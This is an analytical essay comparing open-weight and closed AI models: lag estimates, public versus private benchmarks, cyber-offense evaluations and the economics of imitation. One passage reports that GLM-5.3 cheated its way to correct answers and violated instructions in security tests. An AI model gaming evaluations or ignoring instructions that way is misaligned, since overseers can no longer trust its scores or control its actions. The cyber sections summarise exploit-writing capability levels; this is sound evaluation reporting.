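If old capabilities keep getting cheaper, followers might match each new advance sooner. Open-weight models provide the best evidence of whether they do, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public.

Comparisons of open and closed models leave out companies that trail the leader but keep their weights private. In April 2026, for example, Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The lag of open models therefore overstates how long a leading company stays ahead of its nearest rival. Comparing countries instead, Epoch AI puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

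To measure a lag, an analyst picks a test and a score, finds the first closed model and the first open model to reach that score, and counts the months between their releases. Suppose the best closed model scores 50% in January and 63% in June, and the best open model jumps from 45% to 62% in October. The open model passes the 50% mark nine months after the closed model and the 60% mark four months after. Averaging the two gives a lag of 6.5 months, while using only the 60% mark gives four.

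### Epoch AI's three measurements

In 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, as TIME reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Epoch AI has since published two more estimates, both based on the ECI, and changed the method each time.

| Edition | When an open model counts as level | What the average covers | Lag |
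|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | It matches the closed model on a given benchmark | Separate benchmarks | About a year (range 5 to 22 months) |
| October 2025 | The difference in ECI isn't statistically significant | Levels of capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| May 2026 | It beats the closed model in at least 5% of statistical reruns | Days, 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months |

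Most of the drop from a year to 3.5 months could come from the change in method, because the October 2025 average starts in January 2023 and so covers much of the same period as the 2024 study. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but Epoch AI rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which was only a month old. Both comparisons can be right because GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are only about four points apart on the index. When frontier scores rise that slowly, a small difference in a follower's score can change its lag by a year.

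For the May 2026 edition, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and found the last date when the frontier was not clearly ahead of it. Their 5% rule favors open models. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the estimated lag grew from four months to six. The choice of rule matters because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scores about two points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, but each model's uncertainty range spans more than ten points.

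The stricter figure is also more consistent with the average gap of eight points, which should take about seven months to cover at the frontier's recent rate of improvement. The generous rule probably explains most of the difference between the seven-month and four-month estimates.

Edwards and Emberson think their estimate may be too low for two other reasons. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see.

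### Public and private tests

The team behind WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, measured this second effect in 2026. They compared open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For most of these, they set a threshold every five percentage points and recorded the time between a closed model passing it and the first open model doing so. This gave about 110 lags.

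Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The gap on both was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The results were almost the same for Chinese open models alone, except that these models were further behind before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024.

The team attributes the difference to open developers training more heavily for public tests, or failing to keep test questions out of their training data. But some of the problems they list would exaggerate the lag especially on private tests. To keep their questions secret, the people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty setup there can make an open model look worse than it is. Some private tests also aren't fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set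 of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed developers' servers. If this raised the closed models' scores, those models would have passed the thresholds too early.

Other problems affect both kinds of test. The first model to pass a threshold often does so by chance, and closed models get more chances because most benchmarks test more of them. Many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the models' developers. The team also used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether a missing model might have passed a threshold first, and overruled it only where it had recommended dropping data.

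These problems make the exact size of the private lag doubtful. The growth since early 2025 is more convincing, because it appears in two sets of benchmarks that don't overlap. The team also suspects, though it calls this speculation, that the lag is longer on real work than on any benchmark, since closed developers have more business customers and so get more feedback from everyday use.

### Which date a lag belongs to

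OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. R1 passed several of its scores 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The WeirdML team takes a backward-looking view, which assigns this lag to January 2025, the follower's date. A forward-looking view would assign the same lag to September 2024, to show how long followers took to match the leader's newest capability.

Forward-looking figures, which date each lag by the closed model's release, make recent lags look too short. If a closed model came out three months ago, any lag measured for it so far is under three months, and the scores that open models haven't matched yet are left out of the average. Dating each lag by the open model's release avoids this.

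But the backward-looking view can make a new open model look further behind than it is. In the WeirdML team's data, Kimi K2.5 has a ten-month lag on one threshold of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles because it was the first open model to pass a score that closed models had passed ten months earlier. The model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

### Evidence that the gap is closing

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds a shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The analysis applies one version of the index to models of all dates and includes only the 23 open models that beat every open model before them. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. By June 2026 it was 3.4 months, when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4.

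The widest gap in this series comes a month before the narrowest gap in the WeirdML team's series. Both results may be right, because R1 was a reasoning model and V3 was not, and the index now consists of hard tests on which reasoning helps. But the two analyses disagree about what happened afterwards.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, suggests why. Dborin fitted a straight line to the lags on the same index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. But when Dborin repeated the analysis for 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis reports, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it grew moderately. So the index seems to show open models catching up mainly because they caught up in coding. The forecast of zero lag, which Dborin didn't take seriously, seems to have failed, since Raschka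 still had Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in December.

The strongest claim that the lag is shrinking comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It divides the history of language models into three eras, measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each, and reports that this time has halved with every era. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview. In the current era of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

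Three eras are very few data points, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the starting models and the tests with hindsight. Their measure is also a poor guide to how far behind open models are at any given moment. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era. By the time an open model had matched GPT-5.2, the two companies had typically released three more models.

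Cloutier and colleagues don't fully trust the scores either. They say Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own combination of tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

Estimates of how long open models took to match o1-preview show how much depends on the test. R1 passed several of its scores after 4.3 months. On SemiAnalysis's combined score, it took an updated R1 8.5 months. On WeirdML, no open model had matched the o1 models after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

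### What runs on a gaming chip

The best open models are far too big for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a gaming chip that costs under $2,500, matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

A July 2025 version of Alibaba's small model Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, less than eight months before. The two models are also close on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The small model's rating of 1,382 falls between those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 (1,367) and o1 (1,398).

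Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer than the lag on benchmarks. The LMArena result is somewhat reassuring, though voters can prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer.

These models would be expensive to create from scratch. The low price of the chip reflects only the cost of running one after Alibaba or another company has paid to train it and released the weights. This lag therefore measures how soon an individual can use a capability privately, without a cloud account. It does not measure how soon a small developer could train a model that has it.

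### Has the lag been shrinking?

The lag probably shrank a lot up to early 2025, though not on every measure. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but about four months to match o1-preview on several tests. Much of the change came from a single release, R1. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI had found Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best open model on that test, 20 percentage points behind o1.

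The evidence since then suggests the lag has been stable or growing. Dborin's average lag over 18 benchmarks is flat. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three and a half months to four, but the difference is too small to mean much because the method also changed. The WeirdML team found that the lag grew on both public and private tests. Of the two analyses that show the lag clearly narrowing, one relies on a single index heavily influenced by coding, and the other on a comparison of three eras.

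Despite their faults, the private tests deserve more weight than the public ones because developers can't raise their scores by training on the questions. On the private tests, the best open models in 2026 were probably closer to eight months behind than four.

Newer models could change this. The WeirdML study seems to predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which impressed even the sceptics at SemiAnalysis, and Raschka's figure of 93 days is shorter than most of the estimates above. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026 and about seven months for furniture assembly in September. A run of short lags on private tests in several subjects would be good evidence that the gap had started to close again.

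### Cheaper capabilities without a shorter lag

The lag can stay stable even though evidence shows that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls several-fold every year. To stay four months behind, a follower has to reach a new level every time the leader does, and that can use up all its savings from the falling cost.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on the ECI and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out 13 months later, scores 148.2 and took 5.8 × 10^24. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could have matched V3 in January 2026 with around 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventh of what V3 took. Moonshot instead used more compute than DeepSeek, and its model scored 15 points higher.

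Open models gained those 15 points in 13 months, or about 14 a year, which is as fast as the frontier has advanced since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. They did so with less than twice the recorded training compute (which mostly leaves out post-training), an impressive gain in efficiency.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier advances. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A follower 8 points behind would have been a year behind at the old speed, but about six and a half months behind at the new one. Some of the fall in the lag up to early 2025 may therefore reflect faster progress at the frontier, with followers speeding up just enough to stay the same number of points behind. If the frontier slowed, the lag in months could grow even if the gap in points stayed the same.

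Savings on an old method also help a follower less when the leader finds a new one. Since September 2024, models that don't reason have improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. A follower that matched the best progress in non-reasoning models would have fallen eight points further behind each year. DeepSeek avoided this by training its own reasoning model within months of o1-preview's release.

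## Capabilities that followers have not matched cheaply

DeepSeek copied o1-style reasoning within months, but followers have been slower to match some other capabilities. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months on average, and by longer in writing software exploits and working out how furniture fits together.

A long lag doesn't prove that an ability is expensive to copy, because followers may not have tried to copy it. A short lag can mean that followers trained for the test.

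### Hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight require an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

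Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a model five months older. In AISI's earlier tests, open models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the lag in this field seems to have shrunk.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier of hacking even when it was released.

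AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than single tasks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and AISI tested it with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the findings of their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It scores how far a model gets from triggering each flaw towards taking full control.

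| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did finish the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it has the ability but can't rely on it.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August and did much better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Judging by that test alone, Z.ai was about four months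 behind Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag. The cyber version of its capabilities index tracks how well models write exploits for realistic systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. If he counted back from August, that would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both results could be right, since a model can have caught up on one browser component and still be behind on other software. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see open models, though its claim that a rival had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview isn't obviously self-promotion.

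### Furniture, long tasks and puzzles

Epoch AI's furniture test uses 60 photos from three IKEA builds. In an early version, staff laid out and labelled the parts of one piece of furniture, gave the models the manual and asked at which step each part first appears. Epoch AI says the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open models trail by about seven months. If the rise was steady, a model seven months behind would score about 36 percentage points lower. Three pieces of furniture are a narrow basis for claims about spatial reasoning in general.

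METR measures performance on long tasks by a model's time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A November 2025 version of Kimi K2 had a horizon of just under an hour, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, a lag of around nine months. But METR ran Kimi through an outside hosting company, which may have hurt its performance. By spring 2026, METR had published nothing on newer Chinese models. According to 4o4-ai, a separate study of hacking tasks, with time estimates from ten security professionals, found that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

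On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples, CAISI measured 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. The puzzles' organisers got higher scores for the two closed models, about 69% and 85%, so comparing those with CAISI's score for DeepSeek would exaggerate the gap. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model was still 17 points behind Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier.

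PortBench, CAISI's other held-out test, measures how well models rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares PortBench scores with scores on public tests, all given as percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
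| FrontierScience, olympiad science | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the result, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

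The results don't clearly show that Z.ai trained for the public tests. The science and mathematics tests have become so easy that they couldn't show a large gap between any of these models. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, which suggests that GLM-5.2's public score is inflated. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Open models also did badly on ExploitBench until August, even though it is public.

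Scores can also be too high because a model cheated. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out some multistage attacks but also violated instructions. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this kind of inflation, so someone has to read what the model did.

### Unable, or not yet trying?

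GLM-5.3 is the best case for telling the two apart. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Z.ai called the model's cyber capabilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which suggests that they were partly a by-product of training it to code.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from its own exploit benchmark. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 fully hijacked none of the programs, while GLM-5.3 hijacked 4%. On this test, Z.ai therefore passed a closed model from February within six months, without paying for new pre-training. GLM-5.2's base model evidently wasn't holding it back. The result doesn't show whether the improvement was cheap, since post-training can cost as much as a developer is willing to spend.

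Followers may also not have tried to catch up on furniture assembly. A company that sells coding tools has little reason to train its model on photographs of shelves. If a follower made a serious effort at spatial reasoning and still trailed by seven months, that would be much better evidence that the ability is hard to copy.

### Possible causes

Large-scale reinforcement learning is the most plausible cause of the lag on exploits and long tasks. The first rounds were cheap, with DeepSeek spending $294,000 on them for R1, but returns diminish. In a chart OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised a mathematics score from roughly 33% to 66%. Such increases cost little while reinforcement learning is a small part of the budget. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total bill 5.5-fold.

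The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 supports this explanation, because more post-training alone closed part of the gap. It also shows that a fairly small company could afford the next step. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, but investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026, so it could raise far more than it earned. If a follower matched the leaders on long tasks with a small fraction of their reinforcement learning, that would be strong evidence against scale as the main obstacle.

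Reinforcement learning also needs environments in which a model can practise. An environment might be a copy of a software project or a mock office full of documents, with a program that grades the result. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can train for public benchmarks by building many environments that closely mimic the tasks. Followers would then do well on the kinds of tasks that public benchmarks cover and worse on others, which roughly matches their record in coding.

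Followers trailed badly in hacking, which the cost of expert data doesn't explain so well, because an exploit either works or it doesn't and should be cheap to grade. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first on a leaderboard in legal and government work and in medicine and healthcare, even though that cost should matter more in fields where only a professional can judge the answer. Some of that expertise may come from distilling Claude, which thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks clearly explains part of the model's performance but nothing close to all of it.

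Feedback from paying users could explain why some models are more useful than their scores suggest. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but Opus 4.5 gave users a better experience, which the researchers again credit to Anthropic's tools. Developers of open models may learn less from their customers, because people who run a model privately send no data back. However, user feedback can't explain much of the lag in hacking, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict that use of their best models and so get little feedback on it from ordinary customers.

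Models need parameters to store factual knowledge, and the small CloverLM fell well short of GPT-3 in this area. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2. thezvi attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its size and notes that its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A bigger model costs more to train and run, but building one doesn't require secret techniques.

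Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the lags above well, though. GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Opus 4.8 on both science tests, and Z.ai improved the model's hacking ability without retraining the base model. A closed-book test of obscure facts on open and closed models of the same size would be a more direct comparison, but nobody has run one, and closed developers don't disclose their models' sizes.

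Models score higher when they use more computation to answer. On the o1 chart, a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised the mathematics score from about 20% to 80%. A follower short of chips might be unable to offer customers that much computation. But AISI gave open and closed models the same token limits, and when it raised the limit on its single tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, each open model still matched the same closed ones. The lag on those tasks therefore comes from the models themselves. thezvi adds that Moonshot reported Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than its closed rivals used, so longer thinking may explain some of its apparent closeness to them.

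The remaining candidate is engineering know-how that nobody writes down, such as how to notice early that a large training run is going wrong. Direct evidence for it is scarce. thezvi judges that Kimi K3 trails the frontier by at least four months and probably six, and is further behind in pre-training than in post-training. The larger gap in pre-training is odd if recipes are what matter, because followers have published a great deal about pre-training. Unwritten know-how might explain it, but so might a shortage of chips or good data.

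Moonshot also has its own know-how. It says two changes to Kimi's design let K3 turn extra compute and data into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. To isolate the value of unwritten knowledge, one would want to see whether a follower caught up after hiring several of a leader's engineers while keeping its chips and data the same.

### What open models can already do

Followers now seem able to do much of the work that people pay for, and to do it cheaply. Cloutier and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, which exceeds $65 billion a year. They contrast this with early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors but, in their view, nobody used it for economically valuable work. Fireworks, a company that hosts models, now processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid developer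 service at the end of March, although token counts don't measure the value of the work.

Judges comparing web pages built by different models preferred Kimi K3's about 76% of the time, against roughly 58% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The Merkle's *China's Kimi K3 Challenges OpenAI and Anthropic With Five Major Benchmark Wins* reports that Kimi K3 also came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks. That result is hard to reconcile with a nine-month lag on long tasks. METR measured a much older model, though, and followers may have improved a lot since. Long office tasks may also be easier to learn than long network attacks, where Kimi K3 usually got stuck halfway.

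Even within hacking, the lag depends on the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. However, GLM-5.2 was far behind on the stages of an exploit that come after finding a flaw.

Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which a leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. On their scale, where the best model of an era scores 100, the first serious open challenger trailed by 36 points in the era of Llama 2 and by 12 in the era of R1. If they are right, an ability is hard to copy mainly because it is new. In late 2024, for example, o1-style reasoning would have topped a list of hard-to-copy capabilities.

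The record in hacking fits this quite well. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and in July AISI warned that its lag figure of four to seven months didn't predict whether open models would match them. In August, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test. In October, Epoch AI reported that for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. But by then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made another very large leap on Epoch AI's cyber index.

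## Imitation costs in AI research and in other industries

Old capabilities get cheaper partly because chips and methods improve. But copying should cost less than discovering even in the same year and at the same price for computing, because a follower that knows what worked can skip the failed attempts the leader had to pay for.

Suppose a research problem has ten candidate solutions, each of which costs $10 million to test. In half of such problems one candidate works, and in the other half none does. A leader that tests the candidates one at a time needs 5.5 tests on average when a solution exists and ten when none does. For each problem it solves, it spends an average of $155 million, including $100 million on a problem that has no solution. A follower that knows only which problems the leader has solved spends an average of $55 million on each, and one that also knows the solution spends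 $10 million.

Followers in AI usually know part of how a leading model was made. When OpenAI announced o1, for example, it said that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but gave few details of the training.

### How much of the bill is search

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's spending. This gives a rough idea of how much a leader spends on searching for methods that work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extends this analysis to two Chinese companies that disclosed their computing bills before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

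| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are imprecise because none of the companies published the cost of its final runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest run in OpenAI's total, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere seems sound.

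Final training runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. During experiments, researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs.

OpenAI's figures are already old. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and reports that the company committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, including what it needs to serve customers. Nobody has published the share going to experiments in either year. That share may have risen, because GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while developing GPT-5 probably took more in total.

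### The most a follower could save

If final runs take a share *f* of the leader's research compute, and a follower has to repeat a share *r* of the rest, then

*follower's cost* / *leader's cost* = *f* + *r*(1 − *f*)

With OpenAI's *f* of 9.6% and its $5 billion bill, this gives:

| Share of the other work repeated | Follower's cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 million | 10-fold |
| A tenth | $930 million | 5.4-fold |
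| A quarter | $1.6 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Half | $2.7 billion | 1.8-fold |

A follower with full information could therefore save at most about 90% if its final runs cost as much as the leader's. Repeating even a tenth of the leader's other work would nearly double the follower's costs. At Z.ai's *f*, a follower could cut costs by a factor of at most about eight, and at MiniMax's, by a little over four.

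The real maximum is probably lower than tenfold, because not all of the other spending is search. Some of it pays for synthetic data, which a follower would have to generate again or get from someone else's model. Some pays for research that will only help later models, so it isn't part of the cost of the models the follower wants to match.

Skipping a given search also saves a follower money only once, while better methods and chips lower the cost of a final run every year. Over several years, the yearly decline matters more.

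If followers skip much of the search, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found mixed evidence. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude on a large scale, fits the pattern. But about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research on video.

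Z.ai doesn't fit the pattern, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Its true share could be even lower, since the disclosed bill leaves out hardware that Z.ai owns. Z.ai may have had to do most of the experiments itself, or it may have skipped many of OpenAI's and spent the savings on new ones. Either would be consistent with the ratio.

### What copying has cost elsewhere

Economists have measured imitation costs more directly in older industries. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected data on 48 new products from companies that made chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They counted all costs from applied research through building the factory and starting to market the product, including the cost of working around any patent. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating company estimated what an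 imitation would cost.

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports that imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation on average and took about 70% as long. Both ratios varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. For about half, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had.

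About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, even though the copy was no better than the original. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products that wasn't in its patents. Similar unwritten engineering knowledge might explain why some AI capabilities are hard to copy.

In the formula above, an AI follower with a cost ratio of 65% would have to repeat about 61% of OpenAI's other work. There is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in AI, but a typical imitator in these industries fell far short of the tenfold saving.

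In larger surveys, copying also usually costs less than innovating, though not much less for major innovations. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers in 127 lines of business what it would cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation and have a significant effect on the market. Harabi (1991), in *Innovation versus Imitation*, reports similar estimates from Swiss companies. The table gives costs as a percentage of what the innovator spent.

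| Type of innovation | Most common answer, new products (Levin and colleagues) | Lines of business answering "over 100%" or "not possible in time" | Median cost (Harabi) | Median time (Harabi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 76–100% | 42 | 80% | 2 years |
| Major, unpatented | 51–75% | 11 | 50% | 16 months |
| Typical, patented | 51–75% | 11 | 70% | 18 months |
| Typical, unpatented | 26–50% | 5 | 40% | 10 months |

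These are managers' impressions of typical cases, not accounts of actual projects. A new frontier model is probably most like a major unpatented innovation. If AI were an average industry, copying the model would therefore cost roughly half to three-quarters as much as developing the original.

### Copying takes research too

Imitation is expensive partly because a company has to understand what it is copying. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and that a firm builds it largely by doing research.

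Their model in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) treats a firm's useful knowledge as

*z* = *M* + γ(θ*S* + *T*)

where *M* is the firm's own research and *S* is its rivals'. A share θ of the rivals' research leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from universities and government laboratories. The firm can use only a fraction γ of all this outside knowledge, and γ rises with *M*.

For example, suppose there are 100 units of outside knowledge, and a firm that does one unit of research can absorb 5 of them. If doing ten units of research let it absorb 50, the nine extra units of research would bring in 45 more units from outside. Leaks can therefore encourage research, contrary to the usual worry that companies will do less of it if rivals can benefit.

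Managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues rated doing their own research as the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of licensing it, taking the product apart or hiring the rival's staff. If companies need to do research to understand their rivals' work, that would also explain why Z.ai spends so much on things other than final training runs. A company that had never run a large training experiment would struggle to use even detailed reports like DeepSeek's.

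Cohen and Levinthal describe an extreme case they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can't tell which new developments matter, so it sees no reason to start again. Even if it does notice the important ones, learning about them costs more because it missed the earlier steps. Cohen and Levinthal also doubt that firms can easily buy their way back in, since new employees need time to learn how a particular company works.

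xAI is a counterexample to lockout. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and by early 2025 its Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels in Scher's data. xAI did hire experienced researchers. But if Shah is right that compute made up for its inefficient methods, a rich latecomer can escape lockout by spending more, which a university or a small company can't do.

### Running out of things to copy

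Imitation may also get more expensive as a follower gets closer. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, model a world in which leading economies discover new technologies and the others copy them. Copying is cheaper than inventing "over some range", but its cost rises as fewer uncopied ideas remain, presumably because followers take the easy ones first. A simple version of this assumption is

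*cost of a copy* = *cost of a discovery* × (*N*₂/*N*₁)^σ

where *N*₁ is the number of ideas the leader has, *N*₂ is the number the follower has, and σ is a positive constant that sets how quickly copying gets dearer.

If σ is 1, a follower with a fifth of the leader's ideas pays a fifth of the discovery cost to copy the next one, and a follower with nine-tenths of them pays nine-tenths. Suppose the leader discovers ten ideas a year at $100 million each and the follower has $600 million a year to spend. The follower eventually settles at about 77% of the leader's ideas. Each copy then costs about $77 million, so the follower can afford just under eight a year, which keeps its share constant. If it had to discover everything itself, it would settle at 60%.

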